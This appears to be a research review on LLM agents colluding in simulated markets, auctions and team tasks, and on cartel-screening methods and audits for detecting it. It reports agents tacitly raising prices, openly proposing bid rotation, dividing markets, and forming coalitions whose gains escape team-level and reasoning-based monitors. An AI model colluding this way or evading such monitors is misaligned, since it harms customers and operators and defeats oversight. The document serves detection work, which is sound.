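Fish and colleagues ran their main experiment on GPT-4 in December 2023 and January 2024. They chose the model because it did best in a preliminary test, in which a single seller had to find the most profitable price by trial and error. Each agent received its unit cost, a price above which nobody would buy, data from the last 100 rounds, and the plans and insights it had written for itself in the previous round. The agents could not exchange messages, and nobody told them that the competitor was a program.

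Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the prompt, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. The first added that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability", and the second added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran each version 21 times for 300 rounds and measured the results over the last 50. With the second prompt, the average price was $1.69, 15 percent above the competitive level. With the first, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level.

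The second prompt gave the agents no new information. When asked whether a lower price usually sells more, agents with either prompt said yes in all 20 trials. The wording seems to have changed what they paid attention to. Neither prompt hints at collusion, so a compliance officer who read only the prompts would have had no reason to object.

Prices also stayed high when demand changed randomly, when the products differed in quality, and when the two sellers had different prompts. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-5.2 with the first prompt. The average price was $1.79 and the average profit was 27.19, an index of 0.43. If both sellers had held their prices at $1.79, the index would have been about 0.9, so prices must have varied widely between sellers, rounds or runs. GPT-5.2 still charged more than the competitive price, but its collusion was less profitable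 than GPT-4's with the same prompt.

### Did the agents fear a price war?

The agents' plans contained 88,419 sentences, and only 239 mentioned a price war. Most of these (221) were about avoiding one, and about 60 percent of the 221 came from agents given the first prompt, which led to higher prices.

To test whether such thoughts affect prices, Fish and colleagues restarted the runs from an early round, deleted the agent's insights and replaced its plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Over 3,024 trials, this raised the price by an average of 3.9 cents. Replacing the plan with a sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered it by 3.8 cents. They deleted the insights in both tests, so the deletion cannot explain the difference. This is good evidence that the written plans influence prices, but the effect is less than a tenth of the 45-cent gap between the competitive and monopoly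 prices.

Fish and colleagues also measured how sellers reacted to each other's prices. When one seller cut its price by 10 cents, its competitor's price fell in the next round by an average of about 1 cent with the first prompt and about 0.2 cents with the second. Because the reaction persists for several rounds, the researchers interpret it as a scheme of reward and punishment. It looks too weak to deter a seller that knew how its competitor would react. If sellers reacted to large cuts in the same proportion, a seller that moved permanently from $1.92 to $1.66 would eventually pull its competitor down to about $1.87, and would still earn about 39 per round instead of 34. The averages could hide rare, harsh reactions, but the agents may well have kept prices high to avoid retaliation that would never have come.

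### Auctions, with and without a message channel

Fish and colleagues also tested auctions in which two bidders value an item at the same amount, v, and the higher bidder wins and pays its bid. Competition should push both bids up to v and leave no profit. Bidders whose prompt said that lower bids mean lower payments earned an average profit of 0.115v, while those whose prompt said that higher bids win more often earned 0.006v. If both had bid almost nothing, each would have won half the time and earned about 0.5v. Dividing the profits by 0.5v gives 0.23 for the first prompt and 0.01 for the second on the same kind of index. Collusion was much weaker than in the pricing game, and almost absent with the second prompt.

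Agents that can talk to each other collude openly. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, put three buyers and three sellers into an eight-round auction with an optional message channel. The prompts asked each agent to maximize its profit and did not suggest how to use the channel. Agents proposed minimum prices and took turns winning. One agent running on Grok 4 wrote, "Let's rotate who gets the high bid".

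OpenAI's o3 model then read the game logs and scored each agent for illegality out of 10. Scores were at least 7 in 75 percent of games for Grok 4, 71 percent for DeepSeek R1, 51 percent for o3 itself, 39 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 36 percent for Claude Opus 4, 23 percent for GPT-4o and 19 percent for Grok 3 Beta. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them.

The ranking deserves little trust because the study does not report how many games each model played or any comparison with human judges. The scorer also counted deals between a buyer and a seller, such as "I'll ask 70, you bid 70", as collusion. Buyers and sellers normally agree on prices, though in a sealed-bid auction this can shut out other traders. The agreements among sellers are much clearer cases of collusion. But the study does not report how much they raised prices compared with games without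 a channel, so it shows that agents will try to form a cartel but provides little evidence of how well they succeed.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers running on GPT-4.1 coordinated more with each other and earned more than sellers running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and they consistently charged more than the competitive price. Sellers' total profit was highest in markets that mixed the two models, although prices there ended just below the competitive level. A monitor that looked only at prices would have missed this most profitable group, but their profit may not have come from collusion. Fish and colleagues note that in a more recent business simulation run by the company Andon Labs (2026), agents that had other ways to communicate used them to collude.

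### Dividing the market

Sellers can also collude by dividing a market among themselves. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* studies Cournot markets, in which firms choose how much to produce and the total output determines the price. When there were several products, each agent came to dominate particular ones without being told to collude. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), which set out to replicate the result, the agents had persistent memory but did not need to communicate directly.

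Two firms can earn more by dividing products between them than by competing in each one. Suppose there are two products with no production costs, and each sells at a price of 10 minus the total quantity made of it. If both firms make both products, each makes 3.33 units of each, the price is 3.33, and each firm earns 22.2 in total. If each firm makes only one product, and a different one from its rival, it sells 5 units at a price of 5 and earns 25, while customers pay 50 percent more per unit.

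In this case, the sign of collusion is a firm that stops making something it could sell at a profit. The firms' prices don't follow each other, and no two sellers charge suspiciously similar prices for the same product. An investigator needs to know the firms' costs to recognise the collusion, because firms also specialize when each can make a different product more cheaply.

### How fragile is tacit collusion?

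Sellers in a real market differ from each other, and this may be enough to prevent collusion. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, start from a standard argument about patience. A seller with discount factor δ values a dollar in the next round at δ dollars now. Suppose that any price cut ends cooperation for good. With the figures from the market above, a loyal seller earns 33.75 in every round, while one that cheats earns 41 once and 22.29 after that. Loyalty pays if

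33.75 / (1 − δ) ≥ 41 + 22.29 × δ / (1 − δ), which gives δ ≥ (41 − 33.75) / (41 − 22.29), or about 0.39.

The condition has to hold for both sellers, so a single impatient seller should break the arrangement. The arrangement should also be weaker if one seller cannot see the other's prices, because that seller cannot tell when the other has cheated.

Keppo and colleagues tested this with a version of DeepSeek-R1. Patient agents had a discount factor of 0.95 in their prompt and short-sighted ones had 0. They ran each combination ten times for up to 1,000 rounds, then ran a smaller check on GPT-5-mini with five runs per combination. The last column below applies the formula above to their average prices, assuming both sellers charged the average.

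| Model and sellers | Average price | Lift above the competitive price | Index Δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, both patient | $1.80 | 22% | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1, one without the competitor's prices | $1.58 | 7% | 0.36 |
| GPT-5-mini, both patient | $2.31 | 57% | 0.14 |
| GPT-5-mini, one short-sighted | $2.00 | 36% | 0.96 |
| GPT-5-mini, one without the competitor's prices | $2.09 | 42% | 0.83 |

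The DeepSeek-R1 results support the claim that collusion is fragile, although the sellers still keep between a third and a half of the possible gain. According to the textbook argument, sellers with no interest in the future should stop colluding altogether, so the agents were evidently not following it exactly.

For GPT-5-mini, the same differences also lower prices, which Keppo and colleagues count as agreement with the main result. But the two patient sellers had priced so far above the monopoly price that they lost most of the benefit, and making the sellers different brought the price closer to the monopoly level. Customers paid less, but the sellers would have earned considerably more, so the lower price is little evidence that collusion had broken down.

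In another test, Fish and colleagues changed their second prompt so that agents preferred earlier profit to later profit, and the average price stayed at $1.69. This is probably consistent with the results above, because a mild preference for earlier profit leaves δ well above 0.39, whereas Keppo and colleagues set δ to zero.

A large and a small version of the same model still reached a lift of 21 percent, with the larger one setting the price and the smaller one following. Language models paired with Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error algorithm, never settled on a stable high price, and the lift was between 2 and 8 percent.

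More sellers should also make collusion harder. Keppo and colleagues report price lifts of 36 percent for three sellers, 11 percent for four and 3 percent for five. However, they measure all three lifts against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as sellers are added. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, calculate a competitive price of $1.37 for three sellers in this market, and the same method gives about $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. Measured against these prices, the lifts are about 46, 23 and 15 percent. Collusion weakens with more than three sellers, but five sellers still charge well above the competitive price.

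How a firm sets up its agent may matter as much as any of this. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) started with agents that set a price every round and saw the full history, including the competitor's prices. Hiding those prices, or replacing the history with a summary, each roughly halved an index of price. The index fell to 0.13 in a setup that made both changes, had the agent decide less often, and had it choose a range of prices with a probability for each. Each version ran only five times and the results varied a lot, so these effect sizes are rough.

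Hiding prices from an agent does not always keep prices competitive, though. Bichler and colleagues also paired an agent that saw everything with one that saw only its own sales and profit. The second agent learned from its sales that high prices were profitable, and it raised its prices after the first agent did. Prices moved in cycles and stayed well above the competitive level, although this was a single run.

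The most effective remedy was a direct instruction to avoid collusion. When Keppo and colleagues gave this instruction to GPT-5-mini agents, patient pairs charged $1.04, close to cost and far below the competitive price. An operator can apparently reduce collusion substantially by adding one sentence, but a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to do so.

### Sellers that share a model

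Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, argue that sellers may drift towards high prices simply because they use the same language model. They base this on a mathematical model of two sellers rather than an experiment. One parameter represents the shared AI's tendency to recommend high prices, and another represents how closely its recommendations follow that tendency. The developer retrains the AI from time to time. The later version of the paper, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, describes updates that respond to performance and combine feedback from the sellers.

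A simplified example with the earlier market shows how this can raise prices. Suppose the AI recommends either $1.92 or $1.47 to each seller. Two sellers that both get the high price earn 33.75 each, and two that both get the low price earn 22.29. If the recommendations differ, the expensive seller earns about 11.8 and the cheap one about 36.8. Let r be the chance that both get the same recommendation. The high price then earns more on average if

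33.75r + 11.8(1 − r) > 22.29r + 36.8(1 − r), that is, if r is above about 0.69.

Above this level, an update that favours profitable recommendations will favour high prices, even if nobody intends it and neither seller reacts to the other. In the full model, Cao and Hu find a similar threshold, below which competitive pricing is the only long-run outcome. Above it, the market has more than one stable outcome, so prices can get stuck at a high level. Operators push a model towards this threshold when they configure it to give consistent, reproducible answers.

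Experiments have neither confirmed nor refuted this drift. Keppo and colleagues did not retrain the model between rounds, so their agents learned only from the history in their prompts. Fish and colleagues deliberately kept their agents' queries out of the developers' training data. The fragility results concern sellers that respond to each other, while Cao and Hu describe a common cause, so both could be right about different markets. Whether the drift happens in practice depends mainly on whether developers train shared models on their customers' profits and how often competitors get the same advice.

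### What each kind of collusion leaves in a log

These forms of collusion leave different evidence, and each has an innocent explanation that an investigator has to rule out.

| Form | Evidence in the log | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement by message | Proposed prices or turns, replies, and bids that match them | A buyer and a seller negotiating a trade |
| Tacit collusion through visible prices | The competitor's prices as each agent saw them, followed by its plans and its own price | Both sellers reacting to the same change in costs or demand |
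| Market division | Agents that withdraw from products they could sell at a profit | Each agent having lower costs for a different product |
| Drift through a shared model | The same model version, near-identical recommendations, and price rises after an update | A similar rise among sellers that use other models |

Agents leave something close to a confession only when they agree by message to collude. For tacit collusion, the best substitute is their written reasoning, but the evidence on it is mixed. Bichler and colleagues found language about the competitor, such as avoiding price wars or holding a high price, in 94 percent of the notes from agents that kept prices high and 34 percent of those from a setup that led to low prices. The difference is useful, but a monitor that flagged such language would also flag about a third of the competitive notes.

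How often agents mention price wars is a poor guide to the prices they charge. In experiments by Fish and colleagues, agents told to prefer earlier profit were 1.8 times as likely to express concern about price wars as agents given the original prompt, but both groups charged almost exactly the same prices.

Lee and Park compared what agents said about their pricing with what predicted their prices, across nine models. The most collusive model reported its cooperative intent accurately but described the causes of its prices wrongly. GPT-5 correctly described the links between three sellers' prices and still charged more than the competitive price. Lee and Park conclude that reading the reasoning is not enough to detect collusion. Their results support a narrower conclusion, that faithful reasoning does not guarantee competitive prices. They did not measure how many collusive cases a reader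 would catch, and a model that openly states its cooperative intent should be one of the easier ones to catch.

High prices are also weak evidence of coordination, even when nothing else explains them. Bichler and colleagues tested several simple algorithms, including one called UCB, which learns only from its own profits and does not use its competitor's price, although it could observe it. Two sellers using UCB stayed near the maximum price, with no messages or plan for an investigator to find.

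To distinguish these cases, an investigator needs a log of the information each agent had when it set a price. Besides usual fields such as the model version, Bichler and colleagues recommend recording the prompt, everything the agent observed, the state of its memory, how the system drew the price if chance was involved, and any change made by a human. Without the observations, an investigator cannot tell whether an agent followed its competitor's price or had never received it.

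### What simulated markets cannot show

In a real market nobody knows the competitive price, and estimating it requires knowing costs and demand. A price of $1.80 is close to the fully collusive price if a unit costs $1, but in the same market it is the competitive price if a unit costs about $1.38. Firms rarely publish their costs, which change from week to week. Investigators therefore cannot calculate the index and have to rely on indirect statistical tests of prices and bids.

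The simulations also leave out much of what limits prices in practice. New sellers never enter, customers never complain or wait for a sale, and no manager overrules the agent. Most experiments have two sellers and a few hundred rounds. Other omissions may make collusion harder in the simulations than in practice, since real agents may have ways to communicate that the experimenters removed.

Another problem is that the models' training data may describe the experiments. Economists have discussed this market publicly since 2020, and textbooks explain why price wars are bad for sellers. Fish and colleagues multiplied all prices by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs, which makes it harder for a model to recall the right price. A model could still recognise the game and behave as sellers in such games usually do.

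Evidence from real markets is scarce. Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu as recent adopters of generative AI for pricing, but Keppo and colleagues note that such systems are too new to have produced much public data. The closest field evidence they cite comes from German petrol stations using older pricing software, where margins rose only if all local competitors had adopted it. This fits the idea that collusion depends on sellers being alike, but it could equally mean that one station without the software was enough to keep prices down.

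## Screening prices, bids and results with the methods used against cartels

Competition authorities often have only prices and bids to go on when they look for cartels. An operator that has stored its agents' results but not their messages is in the same position. Abrantes-Metz and Bajari write in *Screens for Conspiracies and Their Multiple Applications* that American and European authorities historically relied on leniency to detect cartels, giving a member a lighter penalty in return for a confession. Screening prices and bids for suspicious patterns lets an authority start without a confession, but an investigator still has to find out what caused a pattern.

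Brazil's competition authority, CADE, has a project called Cerebro that searches procurement data for signs of cartels. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, two of its staff, Neves and Bussmann, put language models into a simulated market to learn when the models collude. The models kept prices above the competitive level without being told to. Neves and Bussmann think authorities use such simulations too little.

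### Prices that vary too little

In a conference talk, Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and Taylor proposed screening for cartels by how much prices and bids vary. High prices are a more obvious sign, but an authority needs something to compare them with, and costs are hard to observe. A cartel tends to hold its price steady because every change needs a new agreement, and firms that have agreed to lose an auction have no reason to work out their own costs.

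The usual measure is the coefficient of variation, which the consultancy Oxera (2018) defines as the standard deviation divided by the mean. Suppose five firms bid 100, 108, 95, 115 and 104 for a job. The mean is 104.4 and the standard deviation 7.6, so the coefficient is 7.3 percent. A year later, five firms bid 120, 123, 124, 122 and 125 for a similar job. The mean is 122.8 and the standard deviation 1.9, so the coefficient is 1.6 percent.

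A cartel could produce this pattern, but so could several innocent causes. The price of a material that all the firms buy may have risen, which would raise every bid and make the firms' costs more alike. The buyer may have published a budget of 125, or a firm with unusually low costs may have left the market. Five firms that use the same language model to prepare their bids could also end up this close together. Chance is less likely but possible. If both sets of bids came from normal distributions with the same spread, the variance would fall this much about 1 percent of the time, so an authority that compared 2,000 such pairs of honest tenders would find a drop this large in about 20 of them.

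The best-known evidence for the screen comes from the collapse of one bid-rigging conspiracy. Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues report in *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (2005) that the average price fell by 16 percent after the collapse and the standard deviation rose by more than 200 percent. The coefficient of variation therefore rose to at least 3.5 times its earlier level. They then searched for groups of petrol stations with unusually steady prices around Louisville between 1996 and 2002, and found none. Neither result gives an error rate, because the first comes from a single cartel and the second could mean either that Louisville had no cartel or that the screen missed it.

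### Losing bids that ignore costs

In an honest auction, a firm's bid depends on what the job would cost it. *Detection of Bid Rigging in Procurement Auctions* (Porter and Zona, 1993) used this to study state highway construction auctions. Several members of a ring bid on most jobs, but only one bid seriously, and the others submitted higher, phony bids.

The test compares firms inside a bidding ring with firms outside it. The analyst first collects measures of cost, such as a firm's distance from the site and how much other work it has. Among firms outside the ring, these measures should help predict both the bids and their order, since the firm in second place will usually have lower costs than the firm in third. Porter and Zona found this pattern among the outside firms, but the order of the ring's higher bids was unrelated to costs.

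For agents that review each other's work, the quality of the work is the equivalent of cost. An operator can check whether a reviewer rejects work more often when it has more defects, and whether this changes for particular partners. A reviewer that ignores quality only for some partners is a better candidate for investigation than one that ignores it for everyone, which is probably careless.

The method needs honest firms for comparison. Porter and Zona could detect the ring because only some of the bidders belonged to it. If every agent in a group colludes, the operator has to get a benchmark from elsewhere.

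### Bids that move together

*Deciding Between Competition and Collusion* (Bajari and Ye, 2003) sets out conditions that bids satisfy if and only if a model of competitive bidding could have generated them. Two of these conditions have become standard tests.

Conditional independence means that, once the analyst has accounted for all public information about costs, one firm's bid should not help predict another's. The test has three steps:

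1. Estimate how each firm's bids depend on public facts, such as the size of the job and the distance of each bidder from the site.
2. Subtract the predicted bid from the actual one. The difference is the residual.
3. For each pair of firms that bid on the same jobs, calculate the correlation between their residuals. It should be close to zero.

Exchangeability means that a firm should respond to its competitors' costs, not to who they are. If firm A bids lower when firm B has a site nearby, it should also bid lower when firm C has one nearby. A firm that competes hard against other firms but does not respond to one particular competitor fails this test.

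Bajari and Ye then asked industry experts about likely costs and used Bayes's theorem to compare competitive and collusive explanations of bids by construction firms in the American Midwest. They needed this comparison because a failed test can have causes other than collusion. For example, if all the bidders know that a road runs over hard rock and the analyst does not, their residuals will rise together on that job.

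*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites the OECD in describing correlation between residual bids as standard cartel screening. It also proves that a test using only one bidder's own prices cannot detect coordination that changes only how the bids move together, which is why an authority should look at pairs of bidders.

### Machine learning and tests that need no cost data

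Huber and Imhof (2019) used machine learning to combine several screens calculated from each tender's bids, such as their coefficient of variation and the gap between the two lowest. They trained a classifier on Swiss construction tenders known to be rigged or honest, and it correctly classified more than 80 percent of the tenders outside its training data. Such a classifier can help an authority choose where to look, but if it misclassified 20 percent of honest tenders, it would produce 200 false alarms for every 1,000 of them. The method also requires proven cartels to train on, and operators have few proven cases of collusion among deployed agents.

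Other tests need neither training data nor cost estimates. In some Japanese procurement auctions, where the lowest bid wins, very few bids were just above the winning one. This gap makes sense for a ring, which must keep its chosen winner from losing by accident, but not for a competitive firm, which could have charged more and still won.

An invented example shows why costs do not matter here. A firm bids 100 on many contracts and wins 200 of them. The other bids show that it would still have won 199 if it had bid 101. If each contract costs the firm c, it earned 200 × (100 − c) and could have earned 199 × (101 − c), which is 99 + c more. The higher bid would have earned more at any cost, so no cost can explain the lower one as a competitive choice. According to *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025), the method of Chassang and colleagues (2022) estimates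 such gains from all firms' bids and allows a firm's cost to differ between auctions.

### Auditing a pricing algorithm for regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, build an audit of pricing algorithms on regret, the profit a seller passes up by not charging the best price given what the others charge. A competing seller has little regret because it charges roughly that price, while a colluding seller charges more and gives up immediate profit. In the pricing game that Fish and colleagues used, a seller at the monopoly price has a regret of about 7 per round, because it could have undercut its competitor.

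The audit uses a strict version called calibrated regret. Let p(t) be the price in round t, u(t, p) the profit that price p would have brought in that round, and σ a rule that replaces each price with another one wherever it occurs. Over T rounds, calibrated regret is

R = the largest value, over all rules σ, of (1/T) × Σ [u(t, σ(p(t))) − u(t, p(t))].

A simpler version of the test would compare the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned. Hartline and colleagues show how a colluding seller could pass it. In their example, one seller can tell which customers will pay little. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its competitor. No single price would have earned more, so its regret under the simpler test is zero. But the seller would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and calibrated regret includes this gain.

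The auditor needs three things from the log of each round: the price, the quantity sold, and the probability with which the algorithm chose each price. In the version from 2025, the audit then proceeds as follows:

1. Estimate what the seller would have sold at other prices. If the algorithm chose a price with a probability of 10 percent and sold 0.4 units, the auditor records 4 units for that price and none for the other prices it might have chosen. Over many rounds, the averages come out right. For a price that the algorithm would never have chosen, the auditor assumes the highest sales that the data allow.
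2. For each price, find the replacement that would have increased profit most, and add up these gains.
3. Repeat the calculation for every plausible cost and keep the lowest result.
4. Add a margin for statistical error and compare the total with a threshold.

The third step resolves uncertainty about a seller's cost in the seller's favor, so it can let a collusive seller pass. Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.10 and 0.20, which mostly settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller earned about 0.169 per round and would have earned about 0.176 by cutting its price to 0.50. Had its cost been 0.30, however, no price on the list would have been better than 0.60. Its estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost and 0.003 at a cost of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller fails if the auditor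 knows its cost but passes if the auditor cannot rule out 0.30.

Not knowing costs is mainly a problem for regulators, since operators that run their own pricing agents know theirs. Getting enough data is a problem for both. Hartline and colleagues give a formula for the number of rounds that guarantees a reliable result. With ten possible prices between 0 and 1, a probability of at least 5 percent for each, a threshold of 0.05 and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives about 290 million rounds. The guarantee is cautious, and their simulation used only a million rounds, but experiments with language-model sellers typically last a few hundred. Language models also do not report the probability of each price, though an operator that has saved the full prompt could estimate it by running the prompt many times.

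### What an audit can conclude without proof of contact

A seller that passes the audit has charged prices that would make competitive sense at some plausible cost. Passing does not establish the seller's real cost or rule out an agreement to behave as if costs were higher. A seller that fails has repeatedly passed up profit. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), the audit can identify algorithms that make statistical mistakes and algorithms that have learned a collusive strategy such as tit-for-tat. The audit alone cannot distinguish between the two kinds.

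US courts generally require an agreement before they punish price fixing, so a failed audit would not be enough to punish a firm. Hartline and colleagues would change this by requiring every pricing algorithm to pass. They argue that the burden is small because good algorithms that pass already exist, and a firm has no good reason to use one that wastes profit. This argument is reasonable for conventional pricing software but harder to apply to language models, which nobody designed to minimise regret and which may set poor prices without collusion.

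Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, add an argument against the main alternative, a ban on all communication between algorithms, including implicit communication. They prove that, for a broad class of learning algorithms, there are games in which learning well inevitably produces valuable information through the players' actions. A complete ban would therefore also prohibit some algorithms that compete properly. The proof relies on specially constructed games, which they accept may not be typical of real markets. The result is a good argument against banning every exchange of information, but it does not undermine a rule against private messages between competitors' agents.

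### From markets to teamwork

Teams of agents usually have no prices, but an operator can still calculate regret if it can score their choices. Nakamura and colleagues do this in Colosseum with three kinds of task: assigning software tickets, moving patients and supplies between hospital departments, and scheduling meetings. In the ticket task, agents discuss their skills and the effort each ticket would take for several rounds, then each claims one ticket or none. The score rises with the number and importance of the tickets claimed, and falls with the effort they require and with duplicate claims.

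An agent's regret is the reward from its best available choice, with everyone else's choices held fixed, minus the reward it actually got. Coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside it. Suppose two coalition members have regrets of 0 and 1, and four outsiders have regrets of 2, 3, 3 and 4. The averages are 0.5 and 3, so the coalition has an advantage of 2.5. Agents that aren't colluding can produce the same gap by luck, for example if the two with low regret happened to choose first.

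Nakamura and colleagues therefore compared runs of the same tasks with and without a private channel between two randomly chosen agents. They described the channel neutrally, and neither version of the prompt mentioned collusion. They tested 19 models with 10 random seeds each and used a language model to score the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5.

The private channel raised the conversation score by 0.51 on average, with a 95 percent interval from 0.35 to 0.71. It raised coalition advantage by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no effect. Advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models, when 9 or 10 would be expected by chance. The evidence supports an increase in suspicious talk but not a general increase in what coalitions gained, although the paper's abstract states that most models show a propensity to collude in this test.

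Even the agents' private messages may be partly innocent. In one that Nakamura and colleagues give as an example of unprompted collusion, an agent proposes to "avoid duplicates and cover more ground", which is what the operator wants. On one of the scoring model's scales, a 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation.

One model, GPT-4.1 mini, showed a clearer effect on actions. In 50 paired runs, the private channel raised coalition advantage by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. Nakamura and colleagues chose this model for the longer test because its first results were high, and they treat the finding as exploratory.

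### Agents that plan to collude and then do not

Coalition advantage rose for 15 of the 19 models when the two agents were instructed to maximise their joint reward. But models with higher conversation scores did not tend to have larger advantages. The correlation was −0.14 in these runs and −0.24 in the runs without the instruction, and neither differed significantly from zero.

Some coalitions made plans and failed to carry them out. Agents running on Kimi-K2-Instruct discussed collusion but gained little from it. Nakamura and colleagues thought other agents might be taking the best tickets first, so they let the coalition choose before everyone else. The coalition still gained little, although better choices were available, apparently because its agents could not turn a plan into coordinated action.

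Other coalitions lacked the power to carry out their plans. In the hospital task, coalitions of ordinary departments often missed their goals because they had few useful actions. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies did much better. An operator with limited time should therefore most closely watch the agents that control shared resources.

Failed plans are still worth investigating, because the same agents might succeed on an easier task or with a better model. Plans that succeed without hurting the team's result are harder to notice. When Nakamura and colleagues told coalitions to benefit themselves without harming that result, coalitions that included the supply agent left overall regret at its normal level, so an operator tracking only the team's score would have seen nothing unusual.

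Coalition advantage can reveal such a group, but Colosseum calculates it for a coalition whose members the experimenter already knows. An operator who doesn't know the members has to test many possible groups. Six agents form 15 pairs and 100 agents form 4,950, and some honest pairs will have a large advantage by chance.

### Copies of one model behave alike

The main difficulty in applying cartel screens to AI agents is that many real teams run on a single model, as did most of the teams in Colosseum. Unexplained similarity between two construction companies' bids is suspicious because the companies have different staff, equipment and habits. But two copies of one model with similar prompts tend to make the same choices and mistakes without any contact.

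Xu and colleagues measured this likeness in a simulated auction. They gave each of 20 models three different prompts, creating 60 agents that bid on the same orders for 200 rounds and could not communicate. They then calculated the correlation between residual bids, as in the test of conditional independence. They repeated the experiment at five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

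The result depends on how well the analyst accounts for public information. The second column below uses only two of the six facts the agents knew about each order, while the other columns use all six, including their combined effects.

| Temperature | Same model, two facts | Same model, all facts | 95 percent interval, all facts | Different models, all facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.147 | 0.070 | −0.025 to 0.154 | 0.006 |
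| 0.3 | 0.110 | 0.053 | 0.030 to 0.078 | 0.000 |
| 0.6 | 0.066 | 0.009 | −0.025 to 0.031 | 0.002 |
| 1.0 | 0.028 | −0.008 | −0.032 to 0.014 | 0.001 |
| 1.4 | 0.028 | −0.004 | −0.024 to 0.015 | −0.001 |

With all the facts included, the interval excludes zero only at temperature 0.3, the one Xu and colleagues emphasise. The decline with temperature is better supported, since a separate test across all five settings gives p = 0.002. The likeness varied between developers, from −0.05 to 0.17 at 0.3. The likeness is probably stronger in many real teams, where copies share most of their prompt as well as their model.

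Small correlations still cause false alarms in a long log. A test of independence at the usual 5 percent level flags a pair when the correlation exceeds about 1.96/√N, where N is the number of shared rounds. For 200 rounds the threshold is 0.14, and most honest pairs in this experiment would not be flagged. For 10,000 rounds it is 0.02, and the test would flag almost every pair with a true correlation of 0.053. Collecting more data increases these false alarms because the test correctly detects that the agents are not independent, but dependence should not be treated as evidence of contact.

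Agents on different models can also behave alike. Xu and colleagues cite a study of forecasting in which the errors of three independently developed models had correlations of 0.77 to 0.78. Forecasters that all give an event a 70 percent chance will have the same error whether or not it happens. Tasks with a right answer, such as finding a bug, probably produce more agreement without coordination than bidding does.

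### How much likeness a real market contains

Xu and colleagues also examined 24 days of auctions on Ethereum, a blockchain where firms called builders bid to have their block of transactions chosen. The data cover 77,684 bids from 39 builders. Much of the similarity between builders arose because some operators lawfully ran several of them. After the researchers removed the pairs they could trace to one operator, a screen would still have needed a correlation limit of 0.81 to keep its false-alarm rate at 5 percent. Removing pairs that submitted bids at the same moments lowered the limit to 0.50, which is still at least 20 times the limit a test of independence would use with 20,000 rounds.

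Longer observation did not help. When the researchers increased the number of rounds thirtyfold for a fixed set of 55 pairs, the correlation that chance could explain fell from 0.153 to 0.028, but the limit based on real pairs stayed at about 0.9.

These builders do not run language models, so the figures cannot be applied to a team of agents. Nobody has established that all the remaining pairs were honest, and any colluding pairs among them would have raised the limit. The procedure still applies, and an operator should set its limit from the behaviour of comparable honest pairs rather than assume that honest agents are independent.

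Similarity did reveal common ownership. At a correlation limit of 0.80, the screen found 23 of the 24 pairs known to share an operator, with an apparent false-alarm rate of 5.4 percent. The AUROC was 0.951, but its interval was wide (0.754 to 0.993) because the 24 pairs belonged to only six operators.

Xu and colleagues conclude that regulators should count independent decision-makers instead of trying to tell conspiracy from common ownership. On one day of the Ethereum data, bidding was as concentrated as it would be among 15 equal bidders, but after the researchers grouped the builders by operator, it was as concentrated as it would be among four or five.

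The number of independent decisions matters even if no agents collude. If two bidders each bid a random number between 0 and 1 and the higher bid wins, the seller receives 2/3 on average when the bids are independent but only 1/2 when they are always identical. Five approvals from copies of one model may likewise provide little more evidence than one approval. An operator can fix this by using different models, without first proving that the agents communicated.

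### Choosing a comparison group

Cartel investigators use control groups when they have no reliable benchmark. In the 1980s, organised crime ran a "concrete club" in New York City that rigged contracts worth more than $2 million, and concrete cost 70 percent more there than in other American cities. Abrantes-Metz and Bajari point out that few things cost 70 percent more in New York than in other large cities, even though many are expensive there.

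Operators of AI agents can often do better than this because they can rerun the same agent. Four comparisons are useful, and they control for different things.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a difference may reflect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies with no possible contact | Model, prompt and task | Messages, or reactions to visible conduct |
| Agents on different models with no possible contact | Task | Likeness caused by the shared model |
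| The same team with and without a channel | Everything except the channel | Collusion or permitted teamwork |
| Agent A from one run and agent B from another run of the same task | Model, prompts, task and opportunity to communicate | Influence between the two agents within a run |

In an invented example, two reviewers run on the same model, and each approves 90 percent of 400 pieces of work. If their decisions were independent, 81 percent of the pieces would get both approvals. In fact 88 percent do, so a test of independence would flag the pair. The operator then gives the same 400 pieces to two copies of the model that cannot communicate, and both copies approve 87 percent of them. Six of the seven percentage points of excess agreement therefore appear without contact, and chance could easily produce the remaining one.

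The comparison is more reliable the more closely the groups match. The isolated copies need the same instructions, tools and past context, since an agent that has worked with a partner for weeks has different memories from a fresh copy. They also have to be truly isolated. If OpenAI had used its supposedly isolated ExploitGym agents as a baseline for honest behavior, it would have set the limit too high and missed the coordination it was looking for.

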